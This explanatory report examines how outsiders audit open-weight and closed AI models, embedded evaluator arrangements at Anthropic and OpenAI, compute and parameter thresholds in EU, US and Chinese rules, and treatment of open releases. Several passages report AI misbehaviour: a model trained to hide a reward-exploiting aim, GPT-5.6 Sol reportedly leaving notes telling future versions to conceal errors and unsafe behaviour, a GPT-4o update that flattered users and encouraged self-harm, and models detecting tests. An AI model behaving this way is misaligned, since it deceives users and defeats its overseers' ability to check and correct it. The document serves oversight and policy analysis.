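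In a 2026 paper on open weights, Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as a release that allowed independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. The interpretability company Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on R1 in 2025. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at which texts activate it. Goodfire found features connected with R1 going back to correct its reasoning, and could change the model's behaviour by adjusting features. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so such work is possible on very large models.

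Anthropic's researchers compared auditors with different levels of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit quirks in the system that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to hide this aim. Four teams that didn't know the aim had up to three days to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

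That was one contest with one artificial fault. It also can't show how much the weights helped on their own, because no team had them without the training data. People who download an open-weight model usually have only the weights.

### What data, code and staff can show

A developer's records can show how a fault arose. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes for its future versions during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An auditor with only the finished weights might never discover this.

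METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a separate review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, for which METR read five passages missing from the public version and a draft internal review, and asked staff more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rely on evidence that the public can't see, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

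### What public weights add

Anyone can audit an open-weight model without asking the developer, who can't choose the auditors, limit their questions or edit their findings. Other researchers can then run the same test on the same file. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models against nine kinds of tampering only because they had the weights.

The file also stays the same. An auditor can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if even one parameter does, and anyone can later use it to confirm that they have the same version.

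An audit of a closed model can quickly go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI went back to an earlier version after people outside the company noticed the problem. Withdrawing the update protected users, but it also stopped outside researchers from studying the faulty version further. With open weights, that version would still be available to researchers and everyone else.

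### When a service runs something else

These advantages apply to the file itself. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can change a model without telling anyone. They may quantise it to save money, add a watermark or introduce a software bug.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 services that nine companies offered for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They ran Meta's published weights themselves as a reference. In one test, they took 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked both the reference copy and the service to continue each passage ten times. They then counted how often two continuations had the same character in the same position, and calculated:

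difference = matches within the reference + matches within the service − 2 × matches between the two

All three terms are averages. If both copies give the same range of answers, the terms cancel out and the difference is about zero. Gao and colleagues asked for the rest of a sentence about a book. The three continuations they print from Perplexity's service all name the same publisher and the year 1988, while those from the reference copy vary. Perplexity's answers therefore often matched each other, which raised the difference. The researchers flagged a service only if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

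They found that 11 of the 31 services gave answers that differed from those of the reference weights. These were all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that could affect the answers.

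A difference doesn't prove that the service is worse. On coding problems, larger differences went with larger gaps in accuracy, but the link was only moderate, and the test doesn't identify the cause. In trials with known alterations, the test caught the typical one 77% of the time, and Li cites later work in which tests of output text did poorly at detecting quantisation. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider knew about the work before publication.

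Each check cost less than $1 and the researchers published their code, so customers can test their own provider. The 2024 results may no longer describe these companies. A more recent study, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), used the same method on shadow APIs, which are unofficial resellers of model access. One reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. Nobody outside OpenAI has the weights of those models, so the researchers could compare a reseller only with OpenAI's own service and could not independently check what OpenAI was running.

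### What the download leaves out

Most open-weight models come without their training data, which auditors sometimes need. Researchers were able to find child-abuse material in widely used training datasets because the datasets were public. Nobody could have identified that material from the weights of a model trained on them.

Outsiders also don't get the developer's internal tests. They can run their own, but they won't know which problems the developer saw and decided to accept, or how it changed the model in response to its tests.

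Records of real use are even harder to get. Closed providers can log how people use their models, but nobody has the full record for an open-weight model, because each company that hosts it sees only its own customers and private copies leave no shared record. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads a month for GPT-OSS-120B, but a download count doesn't show what people do with the model. An auditor can therefore learn what such a model can do, but not how much harm or good it does.

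### Who can audit a trillion-parameter model

A student can run Qwen3-8B on a laptop and inspect every layer. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs an eight-GPU server, which would cost about $29,000 to rent for two weeks at the November 2026 market rate, not including pay for someone who knows how to use it.

Retraining such a model takes much more memory than running it. The usual method keeps four numbers for every parameter: the parameter itself, the latest correction and two running averages that steady the training. At 16 bits each, that is 8 bytes per parameter, or 22.4 TB for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill more than ten of those servers. Auditors need far less memory if they train a small add-on and leave the original parameters unchanged, but they may then underestimate what a richer attacker could achieve.

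Recording internal activity also takes a lot of storage. Qwen3-8B produces a vector of 4,096 numbers after each of its 36 layers. Saving all of them at 16 bits takes about 295 KB per token, or 295 TB for a billion tokens. Researchers usually save only one or a few layers. Larger models have longer vectors, so the same study takes more storage.

Most researchers will therefore study the largest open models through a hosting company. Gao and colleagues made this point about Llama 3.1 405B, which is about a seventh the size of K3.1 Pro. Researchers who use a hosting company can only send queries, as with a closed model, and have to trust that the service runs the published weights. Even AISI used other companies' services to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In practice, only governments, companies and well-funded laboratories can work directly with the weights of the biggest models, while almost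 everyone can do so with smaller models.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Closed developers have begun to give a few outsiders much deeper access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. The six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

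Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies and could leak it. Architecture normally includes the settings that determine a model's parameter count, so even METR's team may not know how large Claude is.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators start with less freedom. SecureBio, for example, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish.

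These terms came out of a dispute. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

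| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, over four months | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview and can redact confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one training run; a second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
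| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

The assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, which can include partly trained versions of a model, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

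In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like" access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is "not comparable" to what Altman promised. The lab takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

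Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to interview staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

### Many auditors or a few with deep access

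An auditor needs the weights, but no one's permission, to find out what a released model can do once someone has removed its refusals. Checking whether a company ignored a warning or broke its own rules requires records and conversations with staff. Embedded evaluators can also study a model months before its release, whereas auditors who rely on open weights are limited to models that trail the best closed ones.

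Deep access is scarce, though. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". An earlier investigation supports this. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Thousands of people can examine an open-weight model, though most will never audit one.

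The developer also chooses its embedded evaluators and could end the arrangement. Outsiders can't repeat the evaluators' work, and redactions may hide the evidence behind a conclusion. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face has an interest in open models, but it is also in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

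Casper, Kolt and colleagues describe ways to let more people examine a closed model without publishing its weights. Auditors could write their own analysis programs, try them on a mock model, and then have the developer run them on the real one. They could also work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is an open problem, because an auditor might be able to reconstruct the parameters from some kinds of output.

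For the most capable models, this kind of access seems a better basis for audits than publishing the weights, because it could give auditors most of what the weights offer, plus the training records, without giving every attacker a permanent copy. The argument for publishing is stronger for smaller and less dangerous models, where researchers can develop methods cheaply and check each other's results. Auditors can then use those methods on closed models, as they did with the attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Embedded evaluation would be more convincing if a second team, chosen by someone other than the developer, could repeat the first team's tests on the same model.

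## Do legal thresholds based on size or training compute work?

Regulators can't have every model examined closely, so lawmakers need a quick way to pick out the models that deserve attention. Most have set thresholds based on parameter count, training compute, or both. Training compute is the better choice, because a developer usually loses some capability by cutting it but can often adjust the parameter count to suit the law without giving up much. A threshold on either measure can still miss a dangerous model.

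### The numbers so far

| Rule | Number | Effect of crossing it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra duties | In force |
| US diffusion rule (January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, closed weights only | Licence needed to export the weights | Rescinded in May 2025 |
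| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Public reports on safety | In force |
| China's draft export rules (October 2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten place | Licence needed to export core technology | Proposed |

President Biden's 2023 executive order also included a parameter count in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered models with "at least tens of billions of parameters" that could perform well, perhaps after some modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order didn't specify whether to count total or active parameters. GPT-OSS-20B arguably meets the threshold by total parameters (20.9 billion) but not by active parameters (3.6 billion). This ambiguity had little effect because the duty to report was based on compute.

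The EU used a parameter count for a different purpose, to decide which models count as general-purpose. A recital, part of the explanatory text at the front of the AI Act, treats having at least 1 billion parameters as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it was also trained on a large amount of data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 switched to compute, so a model now normally qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. GPT-2 meets the recital's parameter threshold, with 1.5 billion, but was trained with far less than 10²³ FLOP.

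A developer whose model crosses the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII that include parameter count, training data, compute, benchmark results and the number of users. It can change the threshold without a new Act.

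In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. He objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but much lighter duties. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Newsom's objection also applies to SB 53, but missing a dangerous small model matters less when the law mainly requires disclosure.

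### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model in any of these cases:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
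- It ranks among the world's top ten.

Core technology means the weights, but also saved checkpoints from training, source code, architecture designs and methods for making training and use more efficient.

Meeting any one of the draft's three tests is almost certainly enough to require a licence, though press accounts differ. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, combines the 2-trillion test with a rule about "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, and doesn't mention the 10²⁶ test. On that reading, Moonshot would need a licence for Kimi K3 because of its size only if it had trained the model on such data. Lawyers read the draft differently. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) joins the three tests with "or". *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*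 (2026), by the Chinese firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, calls them alternatives and treats the data rule as separate. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, agrees after three days studying the draft.

The data rules apply to models of any size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Companies couldn't export a model trained on "core data", and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data" unless that data was lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and met several other conditions. A model that qualifies for either exception can still need a licence because of its size or compute, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out.

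The law firm Han Kun has asked how the 2-trillion-parameter test applies to mixture-of-experts models. If regulators counted active parameters, no known Chinese model would come close, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion. ChinaTalk and the Chinese press count total parameters. Citing Epoch AI, ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above 2 trillion by 20 October: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 from the search company Baidu, Qwen3.8-Max, and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose parameter counts match those of Qwen3.8-Max. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

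The top-ten test is the vaguest. It relies on public rankings by mainstream testing bodies and large platforms, which can cover overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency "or others". The draft doesn't name a ranking, so a model could qualify by coming ninth on one narrow list, and a cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone. Akin notes that the ranking counts at the time of export, so a company might need a licence in March but not in June because competitors had overtaken its model.

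The ministries' draft rules would still let Chinese companies release or sell models abroad in several ways. Weights and research that are already public fall outside the rules. New open releases would get an automatic licence, as would a Chinese company that installs its own model in its own data centre abroad. Companies would not need a licence to sell access through an API or an app, or to provide a lightweight version that runs on a customer's device, but they would need one to deliver the weights to a foreign customer. Alibaba, for example, could go on selling Qwen4-Max, a closed model with 2.4 trillion parameters, through its API in China, but would need a licence to install it on a foreign bank's servers.

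Rong (2026) writes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters, falls short of the size test but ranks in the global top ten, so it would need a licence if DeepSeek hadn't already published the weights. ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt because Baidu has kept it closed. The exemption for published weights doesn't extend to unpublished training code, so Moonshot's code for K3 is still core technology.

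The rules are not final. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December. One part has applied since 16 October. Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies have to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it there or pass control of it to a foreign owner, even for deals already under way. A WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received clearance for open releases and overseas licensing. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

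### How a model passes the size test and misses the compute test

Training compute depends on active parameters, because a model uses only those for each token:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, so each token of training text takes about 6 × 104 billion = 624 billion FLOP. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, Moonshot would have to train it on about 160 trillion tokens (10²⁶ ÷ 624 billion). Qwen trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion.

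The table applies the formula to several models. The figure for K3.1 Pro assumes that Moonshot also used 36 trillion tokens. The last row shows an invented dense model of the same total size.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ | No | No |
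| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Dense model | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 36 trillion | 6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

K3.1 Pro easily passes China's size test, but its estimated training compute is less than a quarter of the compute threshold. Although this estimate is rough, it agrees with Epoch AI's figures, which ChinaTalk cites. According to those figures, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October. With the compute test alone, the draft would have covered none of China's models.

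ChinaTalk argues that training compute understates how capable mixture-of-experts models are, and that total parameters track the Chinese frontier much better. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they build large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token. The argument makes sense for knowledge, which follows total parameters more closely than active ones. It is weaker for general ability, because size and score are almost unrelated among models with 500 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

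Whether a size threshold works also depends on the ministries' purpose. ChinaTalk reads the controls on large models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property. A government that wants to keep valuable technology at home can reasonably use size as a sign of value, even if size is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the model.

### Which number is easier to check

Anyone with the weights of a model such as Qwen3-8B can count its parameters in minutes. For a closed model, outsiders have to trust the developer's count. Their own estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.5 to 9.7 trillion parameters, so a regulator relying on them couldn't tell whether the model was above a 2-trillion threshold.

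Parameter counts also need rules about what to include. DeepSeek's figure for V4.1 Flash, for example, leaves out 196.6 billion parameters in lookup tables. A future model with 1.9 trillion parameters plus the same tables would exceed China's threshold only if the tables were counted.

Regulators can't measure training compute directly from the weights, so they depend on the developer's records, which they can compare with chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills. Under the EU's guidelines, a developer can estimate the total from its hardware or from the model's design, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

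The hardware method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the hours they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. An NVIDIA H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. At 40% of that speed, it does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At $4.50 per chip-hour, the price Nebius listed in May, that would cost about $310 million. A regulator may struggle to verify a compute figure to within 30%, but a company can hardly hide whether it rented 29,000 chips or 300.

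Another advantage of compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can notify a regulator early. California's law covers a developer once it begins training a model it intends to take past the threshold. Parameter counts are also known in advance, but benchmark scores aren't.

### Which number is easier to design around

The parameter count is a design choice, as ChinaTalk points out, and a lab could build a model just under the 2-trillion threshold that performs almost as well. By DeepMind's scaling formula, cutting a dense model from 2 trillion to 1.9 trillion parameters raises its loss by about 0.0005, compared with a total loss of at least 1.69. These sizes are far outside the formula's tested range, but nothing suggests that 5% fewer parameters would make a noticeable difference. A lab could also split one system into two 1.5-trillion-parameter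 models and send each request to the better suited one.

A developer close to a compute threshold can stop just short of it, since using 5% less compute would weaken the model only slightly. Staying far below the threshold is harder, because a developer that uses a tenth of the compute has to make up for it with better data or methods, such as distillation.

A student model can gain abilities that took far more compute to develop in its teacher, as Qwen2.5 32B did from DeepSeek's R1. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which would include a teacher's answers, but generating those answers takes little compute. If a model the size of K3.1 Pro wrote 1 trillion tokens for a student, at two FLOP per active parameter per token, it would use about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or a hundredth of the estimated compute used to train the teacher.

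New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Applying that rule requires proof that distillation took place, which is hard to get when a company collects answers from a rival's model through an API and doesn't admit it.

### Computation after the main training run

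A threshold that counted only the main training run would miss a growing share of training compute. Reinforcement learning takes about two FLOP per active parameter to generate each token and another six to train on it. Moonshot would double K3.1 Pro's estimated compute by generating and training on about 27 trillion tokens this way. SB 53 and the EU rules both count this compute.

No training-compute threshold counts the computation a model does while answering. Extended reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Epoch AI's index without any change to its parameters or training compute. A customer who pays for more reasoning, or runs many copies on one problem, gets a more capable system without changing whether the model crosses a threshold on size or training compute.

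Compute thresholds also miss small modifications. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, a third is about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The attacks that tried to restore dangerous biology knowledge to those models ran for 17 hours on two H200s and used at most about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of that limit. The limit makes sense for a firm that adapts a model to its own customer service and shouldn't have to document somebody else's training run, but it doesn't protect against people who remove safeguards.

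### Strong models below the line

GLM-5.3 may be the most awkward case for numerical thresholds, since it led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index in October but has only 753 billion parameters, well under half of China's limit. With 40 billion active parameters, it would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and 420 trillion to reach 10²⁶.

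A fixed threshold becomes a worse guide over time, but people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen sixfold a year since the US order of October 2023, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, a developer in late 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 5 × 10²³, not much more than GPT-3 took. A government worried about a specific dangerous ability would therefore need to lower its threshold every year. But companies' budgets are also growing, so a growing number of ordinary models cross a fixed threshold, and a government that wants to watch only the few most advanced models would need to raise it.

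The US diffusion rule, which covered exports of chips and weights, used a threshold that moved with the frontier. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (2025) describes a leaked draft in which a closed model above 10²⁶ operations needed no licence if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen automatically as open models improved. This is sensible for export controls, since guarding weights achieves little when anyone can download better ones. It would be a poor way to limit misuse, because every strong open release would loosen the rule for closed models.

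### Capability tests and rules for companies

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. If the worry is that a model can break into company networks, a test on AISI's simulated network measures that better than parameter count does. China's draft already contains such tests for AI agents. Planning technology, for example, would need an export licence if it can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and a 90% success rate on the subtasks.

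Such figures depend heavily on the choice of tasks, even though they look exact. A company could report 89% on a hard set of jobs and 97% on an easy one, so the law would also have to specify the test, and developers could then train for it. Models are also increasingly able to detect when they are being tested. Testing is expensive as well: ten attempts at AISI's network with Opus 4.5 cost about $850 in usage fees, excluding salaries, and measured only one skill. A biology test would cost much more because it would need people in a laboratory.

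Rules can apply to companies instead of individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposed regulating developers according to something like their annual spending on AI research. A company's safety practices, security and internal use of unreleased models affect every model it builds, and it can't avoid the rule by making one of them slightly smaller. SB 53 partly takes this approach with its $500 million revenue test. But revenue is a weak sign of what a company can build, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars to train a model before it earns anything. Rules for companies also don't cover people who download and alter an open-weight model.

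### The case for a number as a first filter

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for thresholds like these to work. Much of what has happened since, including the rise of reasoning models and of distillation that takes little compute, supports the factual part of her argument.

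Most defenders of thresholds accept these limits and make a narrower claim. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is a good way to decide which models deserve a closer look, but that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what a developer must do. A closer look means testing the model's abilities, which would be wasteful for every chatbot that a university trains. A compute threshold spares almost all small developers, and it is simple enough for a company to know in advance whether the law applies. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from the same CCTV-linked account, similarly defends China's numbers as a way to save companies from guessing what regulators think.

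A compute threshold can be less accurate if regulators can add the models it misses. Under SB 53, the law's duties don't apply to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and no state official can bring it under the law even if it turns out to be good at hacking. The EU handles this better, because the Commission can designate GLM-5.3 or any other model on the EU market that has an alarming test result despite little training compute. That power depends on good testing of models below the threshold to find out which ones to designate. AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without needing a threshold, because its benchmark scores and public weights had already drawn their attention.

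## How do governments treat open releases?

Most AI laws put duties on the company that provides a model and assume that the company keeps control of it. The company has to watch for misuse, respond to serious incidents and, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. Moonshot can do this for customers of its own API, but not for people who run Kimi K3 on their own servers. The EU asks less of developers who release open-source models, unless the models are among the most powerful. The US has no general rules for open releases, though its officials and companies spent much of 2026 arguing about Chinese ones.

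### Whom a government can still reach

A government can require a developer to test a model before release and can fine the developer afterwards. These measures work less well on a developer in another country, unless it also wants to sell its API or other products locally. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but people who already have the files can upload them elsewhere, as they did with Meta's first LLaMA models.

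Regulating cloud companies gives governments more control over the use of large models than of small ones. Few people can run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on their own hardware, so most users depend on a company that a government can regulate. Someone who runs Qwen3.8 27B on a laptop doesn't need a hosting company.

Governments can also tell agencies, contractors and other businesses not to use a model, but some won't know they have it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the US economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product. For example, Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi. None of these rules affects a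 criminal who has a private copy and is already breaking the law.

### What the EU asks of open models

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of part of the AI Act, lists four main duties for anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU:

- Keep technical documentation on how the model was built and tested, and give it to regulators who ask.
- Tell companies that build the model into their products what it can and can't do.
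- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, which cover documentation. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. The documentation duties exist to help people understand a model, and publishing the weights with information on design and use already does much of that. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, which explains the exemption, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright, so the other two duties still apply.

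To qualify, the developer has to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture, usage and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It can require users to credit the developer or to share altered versions on the same terms. It can also forbid some dangerous uses, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires companies to get a separate agreement once they have a certain number of users.

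GLM-5.2's MIT licence meets these conditions. The licences for Kimi K3 and Amazon Ergo don't appear to, because larger companies need a separate agreement before they can sell access. GLM-5.2 doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition because Zhipu left out information on its training data, but the AI Act's exemption doesn't require that information.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The developer then has all four duties, and must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission reasons that a model isn't safe just because outsiders can inspect it. Kimi K3 probably exceeds the threshold, going by the rough estimate for K3.1 Pro, in which case its licence doesn't change its developer's duties. In practice, the lighter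 rules help developers of models that are smaller or cheaper to train.

Some of the extra duties suit open models badly. A developer can't report incidents that happen on other people's computers if it never hears about them. The Commission also counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, though theft matters little once anyone can download them. A developer can still evaluate an open model before release as thoroughly as a closed one.

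The law must also settle who is responsible for a model after others copy or change it. When a developer uploads a model to a hosting site, the developer is the provider and the site isn't. People who remove a model's refusals don't normally become providers either, because they use far less than the threshold of a third of the original training compute. The Commission set the threshold that high partly because the original developer couldn't foresee the effects of so large a change. By the same logic, the developer should plan for small changes it can foresee, including the removal of the model's safeguards.

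A developer outside the EU can also state clearly that nobody may distribute or use its model there. If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. It would have to document a model that it didn't train, probably without the developer's records.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require changes and order a recall. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Models on the EU market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

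The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). The copyright questions went to companies that hadn't published a training summary or joined informal talks with the AI Office (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Open-source developers must publish that summary too, so some of them may soon learn how strictly the Commission will enforce the requirement.

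*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could switch off a closed model for every European customer, but a recall of the open model K3 would leave existing copies running.

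Open weights make it easier for the European Commission to test a model. A 2026 EU regulation covers how the Commission gets access to models for testing, through an API or other means that can include source code. If a model's weights are open, Commission staff with the necessary hardware can download them and start testing without the developer's help.

### The US advice of 2024

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, what to do about open-weight models. In July 2024 the agency advised the government to monitor them but not restrict them for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the marginal risk and benefits of open weights, assess it regularly, and act if the risks grew.

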